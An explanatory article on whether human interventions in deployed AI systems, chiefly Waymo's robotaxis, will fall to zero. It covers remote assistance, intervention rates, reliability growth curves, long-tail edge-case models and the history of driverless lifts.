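# Do human interventions in deployed AI systems fall to zero?

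## What counts as a human intervention

Many commercial artificial intelligence systems still depend on people. Drivers take the wheel from driving software, office staff answer questions from driverless taxis, and editors correct machine-written text before customers see it. In each case a person intervenes by supplying a decision, correction or action that the makers meant the system to supply itself. Developers track how often this happens because a system that needs fewer interventions is, in one sense, more autonomous. Forecasters disagree over whether interventions will fall to zero as systems improve, partly because they count different things.

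### The people behind one robotaxi trip

Waymo runs a service of robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software, in several American cities. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, covers most of the people who might take part in a single ride.

During testing, a vehicle may carry a safety driver, whose job is to take over when needed. Waymo lets its safety drivers take over at any time for safety, to obey traffic law or out of regard for "community values", and it expects more takeovers in unusual traffic. A takeover therefore doesn't prove that the software was about to make a mistake. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California recorded takeovers in testing as "disengagements", under a legal definition with loopholes, until new rules in April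 2026 ended those reports.

The driver's seat is normally empty when a self-driving car carries paying passengers, but a distant worker can still help. In remote assistance, this worker sends advice or confirmation while the vehicle's software keeps driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern. The software sends a question to the worker, who looks at the camera feeds and confirms which lane the cones close. In harder cases the worker proposes a path, which the software can follow or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the worker does not watch the car beforehand and answers only when a request comes in. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes driving itself and "any immediate safety critical interventions" from the term.

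In remote driving, a distant worker directly controls a vehicle's movement. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' new rules, *Order to Adopt*, define a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering. The word "teleoperation" is best avoided because writers use it inconsistently, as FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) notes.

Companies draw the line between advice and control in different places. Seven of them wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026 about what their remote staff may do. The truck developer Aurora allows advice only, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Tesla, in its own letter, allowed direct control as a last resort: staff may take over a car that is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo wrote that it has no remote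 drivers. It does have a tool with which specially trained staff can make a stopped car creep out of a high-speed traffic lane at 2 mph, with the wheels at fixed angles, though nobody had used it outside training by February 2026. That seems to me-

rit the name of remote driving under California's definition, or at least to come close to it.

If the car cannot continue at all, it needs retrieval, which means someone must physically recover it. Waymo sends a roadside worker who unlocks the car, gets into the driver's seat and drives the passenger to the destination; in other cases a tow truck comes. People outside the company also retrieve cars. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who scanned a code on the side of an unresponsive car to reach Waymo's staff, climbed into the front seat, switched off the autonomous system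 and drove the car into a parking garage.

After the ride, the car goes back to a depot, where someone may have to clean it. Reist (2026) interviewed a contract worker from Waymo's San Francisco depots about this work in *Cleaning Up Poop*. The article is openly hostile to Waymo, but the need for cleaning is not in dispute.

Cleaning a car is not an intervention, because no engineer meant the driving software to wipe a seat, even though the trip depends on it. Sending a roadside crew to fix a flat tyre is similar, since a flat has little to do with the software's judgement. Requests for advice are harder to classify. Waymo wrote to Markey, in the same set of letters as Interiano, that its software settles the vast majority of its requests before a worker has answered. A worker who gives no answer has not intervened, though the request may still have taken up some working time. An analyst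 could count requests, answers, or only answers that changed the car's plan, and get three different totals for the same day's driving.

### The same acts in other products

Outside driving, people intervene at three main points. They review a system's output before it reaches a customer, as an editor does with a machine translation. They correct errors after the output has taken effect, for instance by refunding a wrong charge. They also approve an AI agent's actions before it takes them. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many actions, such as editing files or sending messages, and it halts until a person permits the next one.

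Review resembles the safety driver's job because it takes attention whether or not anything is wrong. Suppose a firm's staff review 1,000 documents at two minutes each and spend ten more minutes on each one that needs correcting. If 10% need correcting, the work takes 3,000 minutes. If the software improves until only 1% do, it takes 2,100 minutes, so a 90% fall in corrections reduces labour by only 30%. To reduce labour much further, the firm would have to leave some documents unreviewed and accept the risk of missing errors in them.

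Approvals have a similar weakness as a measure. A company can require an agent to ask before every payment, however reliable the agent is, and can remove that requirement the next day. The number of approvals would then drop to zero with no change in the agent's ability.

### Rate, count and minutes

The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by exposure, the amount of work over which someone counts them:

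rate = interventions / exposure

Intervention rates can be measured per mile, trip, order or agent session, and the choice of unit changes how frequent interventions seem. Waymo reported more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or roughly ten miles a ride, so one intervention per 1,000 miles would be about one per 100 rides.

Miles per intervention is the inverse of the intervention rate, and it makes late progress look larger than it is. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 removes 500 interventions from every million miles, while doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 removes only 50.

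The time that people spend on interventions follows from the rate:

total human work = rate × exposure × minutes per intervention

With invented numbers, a growing robotaxi fleet might look like this:

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1,000,000 | 30,000,000 |
| Interventions per 10,000 miles | 10 | 1 |
| Miles per intervention | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Number of interventions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
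| Minutes per intervention | 2 | 10 |
| Total minutes | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Minutes per 10,000 miles | 20 | 10 |

In this example, which is not a forecast, the intervention rate has fallen tenfold, but the fleet drives thirty times as far, so the number of interventions has tripled. The software now handles the easy cases, and the cases that still need people take five times as long on average. Total work is therefore fifteen times what it was, and the time spent per mile has only halved. The number of interventions falls only if the rate falls by a larger factor than use of the system grows, and the total time also depends on which cases remain.

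Different kinds of intervention need separate totals. If remote staff answer one request every 100 miles and each takes half a minute, they spend 100 minutes on requests over 20,000 miles. One retrieval in the same distance, which takes an hour including travel, adds 60 minutes. Retrievals are then 200 times rarer than requests but account for more than a third of the total time.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend waiting or doing other work. A safety driver in a car that averages 25 mph spends 24,000 minutes on 10,000 miles, whether they take over ten times or never. A broader measure, human minutes per unit of work, divides all staff time spent supporting a system by exposure. It includes the time of cleaners, remote workers between requests, and agents who answer passengers' calls. Waymo adjusts the number of these agents as ridership grows, and better driving would do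 little to reduce questions about promotions or lost phones.

### Operating domain and supervision

An intervention rate describes a system in a particular operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it or regulators approved it. Waymo's approved domain in California includes freeways and city streets, all speed limits, rain, fog and night, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The company can narrow its operations further from day to day, for example by keeping cars away from a parade or routing the fleet around a closure that one car has found.

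A fleet's choice of where to drive can change its intervention rate without any change to the software. If cars need ten interventions per 10,000 miles downtown and one in the suburbs, a fleet that splits its miles evenly between the two has a rate of 5.5. If it cuts downtown driving to a tenth of its miles, the rate drops to 1.9, a fall of about two thirds. Expanding into a harder city could raise the rate even while the software improves.

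Supervision matters as much as place. The engineering body SAE International publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0, no sustained automation, to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, which SAE calls "driver support" according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, a person must supervise throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving while engaged, but at Level 3 someone must be ready to take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on a person in the car to take over, though Level 4 works only in the conditions it was designed for.

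These levels describe intended roles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Similarly, a car could go a year without a correction and still count as supervised, or request remote advice on every trip and still count as unsupervised.

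### Four meanings of "trends toward zero"

Someone who says that interventions are trending toward zero may mean that the rate is falling, that the count is falling, that human minutes per unit of work are falling, or that soon no one will need to be available. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. If the rate per mile halves every year while mileage doubles, the count stays the same. Minutes per mile can fall with no change in the rate because staff get better tools and answer faster.

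Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. An engineer comparing two versions of the software wants the rate, measured in the same operating domain. A fire crew stuck behind a stalled car has more reason to care about the count, since the car blocks them even if others have driven millions of miles without incident. The minutes people spend on interventions determine how much the service costs to staff.

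Availability is the most demanding of the four. Waymo wrote in 2024 that its software "needs less help" as it improves, but that a human is still "a touch of a button away". Even a rare request may be too important to leave unanswered. The law can also require people to be available however rarely they intervene. According to the California State Assembly, a 2024 state law requires driverless car companies to provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency responders. Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV can order a company to put a test driver or support worker back in its test vehicles.

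There are three broad views of where this leads. The first is that interventions shrink toward zero, because developers learn from each failure and the fix reaches every copy of the system. The second is that the rate levels off at a floor above zero, because rare situations that no developer has prepared for keep arising. The third is that the human work moves to other people and tasks, so the count falls in one place while new work appears in another.

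## The case that interventions shrink towards zero

People who expect interventions to die out point out that the robotaxis in a fleet run copies of the same program, so engineers can correct a mistake in every car with one update. A human driver who misjudges a junction may do better next time, but other drivers don't learn from it. As long as engineers fix faults faster than new ones turn up, the fleet should need fewer interventions per mile each year.

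Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a "data flywheel", a repeated cycle of driving, finding faults and retraining. Waymo says this cycle can "systematically address the long tail of driving scenarios", meaning the many types of situation that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what a car encounters. Waymo does not forecast there that calls for help will end. The case for zero reaches that conclusion by assuming that the cycle continues.

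### From a single failure to a fleet-wide fix

When a car needs a remote worker to confirm which lane the cones have closed, its log can record the sensor data, the software's plan and the worker's answer, which is most of what an engineer needs to recreate the problem.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a program called the Critic searches the company's driving records for poor driving, whether or not anyone intervened. Waymo then generates better ways of handling the same event and trains the driving software on them. The Critic checks in simulation that the new version has corrected the fault, and Waymo releases it once a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo also trains the software in the simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards good driving and penalises bad.

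The retest works only if the simulated traffic can react. In a plain replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the car behind doesn't respond, and the test is invalid from then on. In closed-loop simulation, other road users respond to the robotaxi, so engineers can compare versions that behave differently.

Simulations can also include events that never happened. Waymo (2026) illustrates its World Model, which generates simulated scenes, with a robotaxi evading a car driving the wrong way. The scene begins as a real event and continues with camera and laser-sensor images that the model generated.

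A fix could pass in a simulator that models physics or human behavior incorrectly, then fail on the road. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the self-driving company Waabi gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on how closely its software's driving in simulation matches its driving on real roads. Waabi devised the test itself, and Waymo also bases its claim to realism on internal benchmarks. An average score can also hide errors in rare scenes, where an accurate retest matters most.

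The whole cycle depends on finding failures to fix. When it reported its California disengagements for 2018, Waymo described those that come with new territory or new skills as "actually a good thing", because each one exposes a problem that the company can solve. It added that it sought out difficult places on purpose. If so, a high intervention rate in a new city doesn't show that progress has reached a limit, since the fleet went there to find faults. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the view hard to refute, because both a falling rate and a rising one would count in its favour. Testing whether the cycle works would require comparing rates in the same operating domain before and after the fixes.

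### Easy faults and growth curves

The most frequent faults show up first and are usually fixed first, so early progress may be misleadingly fast, with the harder work still ahead. People who expect the intervention rate to keep falling can answer that engineers have known this pattern for decades. Reliability growth models, the standard curves for how a failure rate falls as testers find and fix faults, already include the later slowdown.

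The NASA engineer Harry Jones, in *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, traces them to 1964. In that year an engineer named Duane divided total failures by total test time, plotted the result against test time on logarithmic scales, and got a roughly straight line. In the 1970s Crow gave the line a statistical basis by treating failures as random events whose expected frequency changes during testing. The result is the Crow-AMSAA model, named partly after the US Army's office for analysing equipment:

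expected total failures = a × t^b

failure rate = a × b × t^(b−1)

Here t is the exposure so far, such as total miles driven, and a is the expected number of failures by t = 1. The exponent b determines how quickly the failure rate falls as t grows. The rate is constant when b = 1 and falls when b is below 1. The second formula gives the current failure rate, which is b times the average rate since testing began.

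If a = 1, b = 0.5, and every intervention counts as a failure, the rate after one million miles is 0.5 / √1,000,000, or one intervention per 2,000 miles. The rate is inversely proportional to √t, so making it ten times lower takes a hundred times as many miles. The fleet therefore needs 100 million miles to reach one intervention per 20,000 miles, and 10 billion to reach one per 200,000.

In general, a tenfold improvement takes 10^(1/(1−b)) times the exposure, so modest differences in b matter a great deal:

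| b | Exposure needed for a tenfold lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46 times as much |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.66 | about 870 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 times |

Jones gives 0.4 to 0.8 as the typical range for b. Duane thought 0.5 could be used for any system, but the US Department of Defense's handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) calls this unrealistic. The handbook gives an average equivalent to b = 0.66 for past systems whose use was measured in time or distance. Its figures come from weapons programmes, though, and it notes that software fixes may work better than other fixes.

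Fleets' exposure can grow very quickly. Waymo's driverless total went from well over 100 million miles in December 2025 to more than 200 million in August 2026. If a fleet's total doubled every year, it would grow a hundredfold in between six and seven years, and 870-fold in just under ten. At b = 0.5, the intervention rate would fall by 29% a year, but the number of interventions would still rise by 41% a year. Growth curves of this kind therefore support the claim that the rate heads towards zero, but the number of interventions would fall only once the fleet's growth slowed down.

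Jones thinks the formula's main mistake is that it has no minimum failure rate. In 14 sets of test data, he found that the final failure rate averaged 14.4% of the initial one. That figure is probably too high, because he calculates the final rate by dividing all failures by the total test time, which includes early failures whose causes engineers may since have removed. Several of the data sets also contain fewer than ten failures.

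His objection is stronger for a set of 56 failures that Crow used as an example, where the curve visibly flattens. Duane's graphical method gives b = 0.717 for these data, so a tenfold improvement would take about 3,400 times the exposure. Crow's method gives b = 0.927, which would require about 50 trillion times the exposure, so in practice reliability had stopped improving.

The Defense handbook also estimates the limit of reliability growth. Suppose engineers work on the faults behind 95% of the original failure rate, and each fix removes 70% of the failures it targets, which is the historical average. The rate can then fall only to 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or about a third of where it began. A company that updates its software every few weeks can try again. A second round of equally good fixes would bring the rate to about 14% of the original, and further rounds would bring it close to 5%, the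 share caused by faults that nobody worked on. Reaching zero therefore requires engineers to work on every kind of fault, including those that have not yet appeared.

The handbook warns that extending such a curve also assumes that test conditions and engineering effort stay the same. Test conditions change when a fleet enters a new city. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept extrapolated disengagement rates for planning but reject them as a basis for safety claims.

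### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described the same slowdown in terms of effort. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he called progress a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% is the third. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work", and estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

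Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week in early 2026. At that volume, a service that completes 99% of rides without help leaves 4,000 a week that need it, and one that completes 99.999% leaves four. If each additional nine of reliability really costs the same, a company that can afford one can plan for the next and could reach any given number of nines.

To explain why self-driving takes so long, Karpathy recalled a flawless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, after which he thought the technology was very close. One perfect trip is weak evidence, because a system that fails on one trip in ten will usually get through a single demonstration. In 2025, he said self-driving was still "nowhere near done".

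His rule fits the growth curve if exposure increases exponentially. At b = 0.5, every nine needs a hundred times the miles, so a fleet whose total miles double every year takes six to seven years to gain each one. He remembered Tesla gaining roughly one nine every two years. But the claim that each nine takes the same effort is one engineer's impression of one company, and he gave no measurements to support it. If each nine took twice as much effort as the last, the early years might look much the same, but the forecast would be far worse.

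### Situations the fleet has never met

A newer argument is that engineers don't always have to find a fault before they can fix it. The arguments from growth curves and nines both assume that they do. In the same interview, Patel argued to Karpathy that much of the past decade's work on self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to cope with slightly unfamiliar scenes, and that models trained on broad collections of text and images now come with much of that. If someone by the road waves the car in another direction, Patel said, "you don't need to train for it".

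Karpathy was not convinced. He said large language models still made many mistakes and had gaps that someone would have to fill, and he did not think developers were getting "magical generalization completely out of the box". The disagreement matters because the answer determines how much lowering the intervention rate depends on driving experience. If a car can reason its way through an event that no fleet has recorded, the rate can fall faster than any curve fitted to past driving would predict.

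Waymo has built part of this idea into its cars. Their software includes a vision-language model, which interprets images with knowledge learned from both text and pictures. Waymo trained it using Google's general-purpose model Gemini, then tuned it on driving data. In its 2025 post, Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so software that only looks for free space could drive past. The vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's 2026 post adds the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision.

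According to the same post, these models are too slow to control a car in real time and too poor at judging space to work alone. Waymo therefore uses them for hints, while faster software that combines camera, radar and laser data drives the car from moment to moment. A separate onboard system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai warns that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't just try again after an error.

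Waymo's examples make the argument plausible but don't show how large the effect is. Neither post gives a figure for how often the model's hints save a car from having to request help. Waymo also insists that nothing replaces driverless miles, because a car driving without a human meets situations that test drivers and simulators mask. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the generalisation argument, in which experience on the road hardly matters. It seems easier to defend the more modest claim that general models leave engineers fewer rare events to handle one by one, and that driverless miles reveal the rest. Forecasters can check how well the models generalise by comparing cities. If they generalise well, a fleet should need much less help in its early months in a new city than it did in the same months in its first cities.

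### A job that did disappear

Passenger lifts once had drivers too, and Waymo lists the lift first in its *examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream*. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) describes how operators brought the car level with each floor by hand and opened and closed the doors. Passengers who jumped in at the last moment could fall half in and half out of the car before the operator had time to stop it.

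Engineers replaced this work a piece at a time. Lee Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* dates the first device that held a lift still while its door was open to 1859, and the first automatic limits on speed to the 1860s. Patents of 1903 and 1913 covered slowing the car near a landing and bringing it level. In 1931 two engineers patented a light beam that stopped the doors from closing on people.

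Gray explains in *The History of Operatorless Elevators* that early push-button lifts answered only one call at a time, so they were no use in a busy building. Some owners therefore employed operators at rush hour and ran the lifts automatically for the rest of the day. In 1925 engineers at Otis, a lift manufacturer, completed a system that stored several calls and picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. Owners had good reason to want it, since operators for two lifts running day and night cost about $4,000 a year.

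Writers date the first driverless lift anywhere from 1900 to 1950, partly because they differ on how much the passenger can do in a lift that still counts as driverless. Henn gives 1900, and says that people walked into the new lifts, looked for the operator and walked out. An Otis engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog says a building in Dallas installed the first driverless lift in 1950.

Automatic lifts worked before the public trusted them. A strike by New York's lift operators in 1945 kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs and pushed building owners towards automatic lifts. Yet Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 magazine report that owners still put operators in automatic lifts until tenants were "brave enough" to press the buttons themselves. Manufacturers added recorded voices to reassure passengers. Staff can evidently stay on after they are no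 longer technically needed, so the presence of remote workers behind today's robotaxis doesn't by itself prove that the software needs them all.

When elevators stopped having attendants, human minutes per trip fell almost to zero, but someone still had to be available. In one 1950s system, a passenger who pressed the emergency button could talk to an engineer through a speaker in the car.

The lift operator is also a rare case. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found that this was the only one whose disappearance was largely due to automation. Others vanished because demand for their services disappeared or a different technology made them obsolete.

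Lifts had advantages that few other machines share. A lift runs on rails in a closed shaft, and its builders decide what else may enter. The operator had a short list of tasks, and engineers could build a device for each. When something goes wrong, the lift can usually stop and leave its passengers to wait for help, whereas a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. A robotaxi company can make its problem more like a lift's by restricting its operating domain, but it can't control what else enters the street.

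## The case that the rate levels off above zero

The usual reason for expecting the intervention rate to level off above zero is that unfamiliar events will keep happening on the street, but costs and laws can also keep the rate above zero. A company may find that the next improvement costs more than the staff time it would save, and a legislature may require people to stay on call however good the software becomes.

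### Two cars with the same record

The best-known argument from rare situations comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) asked what a developer would have achieved after a billion miles of testing. He imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. One car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The other is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles.

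After a billion miles, testers of the car with 100 kinds of fault have met each kind about ten times and, with luck, engineers have fixed them all. Testers of the car with 100,000 kinds have met about 1% of them. Engineers have fixed those roughly one thousand faults, but the car's average distance between surprises has risen only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

At the start of testing, failure rates wouldn't distinguish these cars, but counting repeated surprises would. In a thousand logged surprises, the car with 100 kinds would meet each kind about ten times, while the other would have only about five repeats in total. A developer whose logs contain almost no repeats should expect little improvement from fixing each fault as it comes.

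Koopman called this problem the "heavy tail ceiling" and warned in a 2018 post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that it could defeat a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process". In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. They use "rare" in a relative sense, for events that designers missed but that a full-sized fleet will meet often enough to cause trouble.

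One reason to expect so many kinds of edge case is that ordinary things combine. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. A car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding up a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give about a million combinations.

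### How fast a long tail shrinks

Koopman's example can be turned into a general formula. Suppose that situation type i comes up p_i times per mile, that situations arrive independently of one another, and that engineers fix a type for the whole fleet as soon as one car has met it. The chance that no car has met type i after n miles is exp(−p_i × n). Types that no car has met go on causing trouble at their old rates, so the expected intervention rate is

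R(n) = sum over all types of p_i × exp(−p_i × n)

After a billion miles, the rate for the car with 100 kinds of surprise falls to exp(−10) of its original value, or one surprise in about 22 billion miles. The other car's rate falls only to exp(−0.01), or 99%, of its original value.

Even the second car's rate does not level off above zero. Hutter (2021) shows in *Learning Curve Theory* that a finite list of types always leads to exponential decline eventually. The second car's rate would fall tenfold with every 230 billion miles or so. At four million miles a week, Waymo's pace in early 2026, the first 230 billion would take more than a thousand years. A fleet that started with a total of 200 million miles and doubled that total every year would get there in a little over ten years.

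On real streets, types differ in how common they are. A standard assumption is that the number of types commoner than x grows as x^(−k) when x gets smaller, with k between 0 and 1. A larger k means that more of the trouble lies in very rare types. The number of types with rates close to x is then proportional to x^(−k−1), and an integral can replace the sum:

R(n) ∝ ∫ x × x^(−k−1) × exp(−xn) dx = ∫ x^(−k) × exp(−xn) dx

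Substituting u = xn brings n outside the integral:

R(n) ∝ n^(k−1) × ∫ u^(−k) × exp(−u) du

The remaining integral is a fixed number, so the intervention rate falls as n^(k−1).

The same result follows without calculus. After n miles, a fleet has met nearly every type that is much more common than once in n miles and almost none of the much rarer ones. If it drives 100 times as far, the typical unmet type is 100 times rarer. With k = 0.5, there are ten times as many types at that level of rarity, and each adds a hundredth as much to the rate, so the rate falls tenfold. With k = 0.8, a tenfold fall takes 100,000 times the miles, because types that are 100,000 times rarer are also 10,000 times as numerous.

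| k | Rate left after 10 times the miles | After 100 times | After 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 40% | 16% |

This is the Crow-AMSAA growth curve with k in place of b, so the long tail could explain the straight lines that Duane drew in 1964. Hutter reached the same law for a program that memorises labelled examples, and Novikov (2026) reached it for learners in general in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*. Novikov argues that the curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur, and only secondarily who or what is learning. He also warns that at least two other mechanisms produce the same shape, so a straight line on logarithmic paper doesn't by itself show that there is a long tail.

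The rate n^(k−1) goes to zero for every k below 1, but the decline can be very slow. At k = 0.8, a fleet that doubles its total miles every year would take almost 17 years for each tenfold fall. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that repeated improvement "won't ever push the rate of failures close to zero", which is a stronger claim than this model supports.

### Rare faults in ordinary software

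Nobody has published a reliable k for city driving, but engineers have long records of faults in conventional software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) present failure data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew 11.7-fold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold. If a power law describes the system, k was about 0.47. They report consistently finding such diminishing returns in their work.

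In a classic 1984 study, Adams examined the history of faults in IBM's mainframe operating systems. Derek Jones notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) that it is one of few studies with data on how much customers used the software, which IBM had because it charged them by machine use. Without such data, an analyst can count faults but can't tell how often each one causes trouble. Littlewood and Strigini cite a result, almost certainly from Adams, that about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. An engineer testing one machine would almost certainly never see such a fault, but 5,000 customers running the system day and night would together encounter it about once a year.

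A large share of the faults were too rare for ordinary testing to find, but this alone doesn't show that Koopman is right, because each rare fault does little harm. The rate depends on how many rare faults there are relative to how rare they are. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball reanalysed Adams's tables and found that the number of faults with failure rates near x was proportional to x^(−1.5) among the more frequent faults and to x^(−1) among the rarer ones. In the notation used here, k falls from 0.5 to about zero. A tenfold improvement would then take 100 times as much use early on, but only about ten times as much later.

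IBM's software had a long tail, but the slowdown didn't keep getting worse. We can't safely assume the same of self-driving cars, because an operating system receives commands through interfaces its makers designed, while a car has to handle whatever appears on the street, including people in costume.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, avoid having to know how common each fault is. A fault that causes x failures per mile contributes, on average, x × exp(−xn) to the failure rate after n miles, because it may have gone by then. A frequent fault has probably gone, and a very rare one hardly matters. The worst case lies between them, at x = 1/n, where the contribution is 1/(e × n) and e is about 2.718. A program that began with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate no higher than

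N / (e × n)

With 1,000 faults and ten million miles, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per 27,000 miles. Ten times the miles lowers that bound tenfold, however often each fault occurs. Under the power law, a tenfold reduction in the failure rate can take 100 or 100,000 times the miles. The two results are consistent because the bound requires a finite number of faults, whereas the power law assumes that ever rarer types keep turning up without limit.

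A large N also makes the bound weak. For Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the bound after a billion miles of testing is one failure per 27,000 miles, although the car failed only once per million miles before testing began. The bound would drop below that initial rate only after about 37 billion miles. Bishop and Bloomfield note that with infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would never change the failure rate.

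They also compared their theory with industrial records. A refined version predicted, to within a factor of three, the decline in one generation of telephone exchange from about one failure a day to about one a year. Its inputs were the initial failure rate and an estimated number of faults. The exchanges' reliability sometimes dropped after long use, apparently because the maker had installed them at new sites whose settings or traffic activated old faults. Robotaxi companies also expose their systems to new conditions whenever they open in another city.

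### What would make a real floor

The rate levels off permanently only if new problems appear as fast as engineers fix old ones. Koopman cites constant change in the world as one reason to doubt that developers will ever catch enough edge cases. For example, a city may try out a new kind of junction, or a shop may start selling a new kind of vehicle.

Suppose A new types of problem appear each year and the fleet drives M miles a year. If each new type causes one intervention before engineers fix it, the fleet will settle at A interventions a year, or a rate of A/M. With 10,000 new types and a billion miles, that is one intervention per 100,000 miles. If the fleet drives ten billion miles on the same streets, it is one per million. The rate per mile can therefore keep falling as the fleet grows, even though the yearly count stays at A. The rate levels off only if A grows in proportion to M,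 as it might for a company that adds miles mainly by entering unfamiliar places.

Delays are more damaging. The calculation assumed an instant fix, but a software update can take weeks, and cars go on meeting the new type until it arrives. If a type comes up p times per mile and engineers need T years to fix it, the fleet meets it p × M × T times in the meantime. Dividing by M gives the part of the intervention rate that delay causes:

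delay floor = A × p × T

This floor doesn't depend on the fleet's mileage, so extra driving can't lower it. If 50 new types of problem appear each year, a car meets each type once in 10,000 miles, and each fix takes two weeks, the rate can't fall below about one intervention per 5,200 miles. That holds whether the company runs a hundred cars or a hundred thousand.

Problems also come in clusters, because many cars meet the same unusual condition within hours, before anyone can retrain the software. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of clock changes, blizzards and Halloween costumes. Some events don't require retraining. When Waymo routes its whole fleet around a closure that one car has found, T shrinks from weeks to minutes, but the cars don't learn to drive through the closure.

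Fixes can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into driving. He thinks this approach makes sophisticated behaviour easier to get but makes it hard to work out which new training examples would correct a recurring error. He calls this speculation, and one case can't show how often retraining fails.

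A fix that fails only delays the improvement. Bishop and Bloomfield show that their bound becomes d times higher, but still falls towards zero, if engineers need d failures to diagnose each fault correctly. A fix that breaks something else is more worrying because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much harm it can do. They add that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing it fail.

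Even so, faulty repairs don't necessarily keep the rate above zero. If each fix introduces q new faults on average, and q is below 1, then N original faults lead to N / (1 − q) faults in all. Brady and colleagues mention a model in which every 100 repairs remove a net 85 faults. In that model q is 0.15, so faulty repairs raise the total number of faults by only about 18%. In an experiment that Bishop and Bloomfield reanalysed, one faulty correction caused a failure far earlier than the theory predicted but had little effect on later progress.

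Novikov's model with forgetting does have a floor. Each time the learner meets a situation it can't handle, it masters it with probability w. Each time it meets one that it has mastered, it forgets it with probability u. The share of encounters that it can't handle settles at

u / (w + u)

With w = 0.9 and u = 0.01, that share is 1.1% however long the learning goes on. If a car meets difficult situations once every 100 miles, it will still need help about once every 9,100 miles. The rate never reaches zero because the learner keeps forgetting, whereas a single faulty repair does its damage only once.

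Driving software trained from examples could behave like this if each round of training made it worse at something it already did well. The usual remedy, which Brady and colleagues describe, is to repeat old tests automatically after every change. A company that replays its recorded failures in simulation before each release can keep u small for those situations if the simulation is accurate. But it can't tell this way whether the software has lost abilities that no one thought to record.

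Zhao and colleagues include a minimum failure rate in their safety calculations because a car's tyre or engine can fail even when its software is perfect. But replacing a burst tyre isn't an intervention, so this minimum applies to the human work of supporting the car.

### If one lesson covers many situations

People who expect interventions to disappear can reply that these formulas describe a learner that can't generalise. Hutter's program recalls examples it has already seen and can't answer new ones. Novikov says that his model leaves out the transfer of skills between situations, which machine-learning researchers regard as central. For example, a driver who has learnt to give way to a fire engine doesn't need a separate lesson for a fire engine of another colour.

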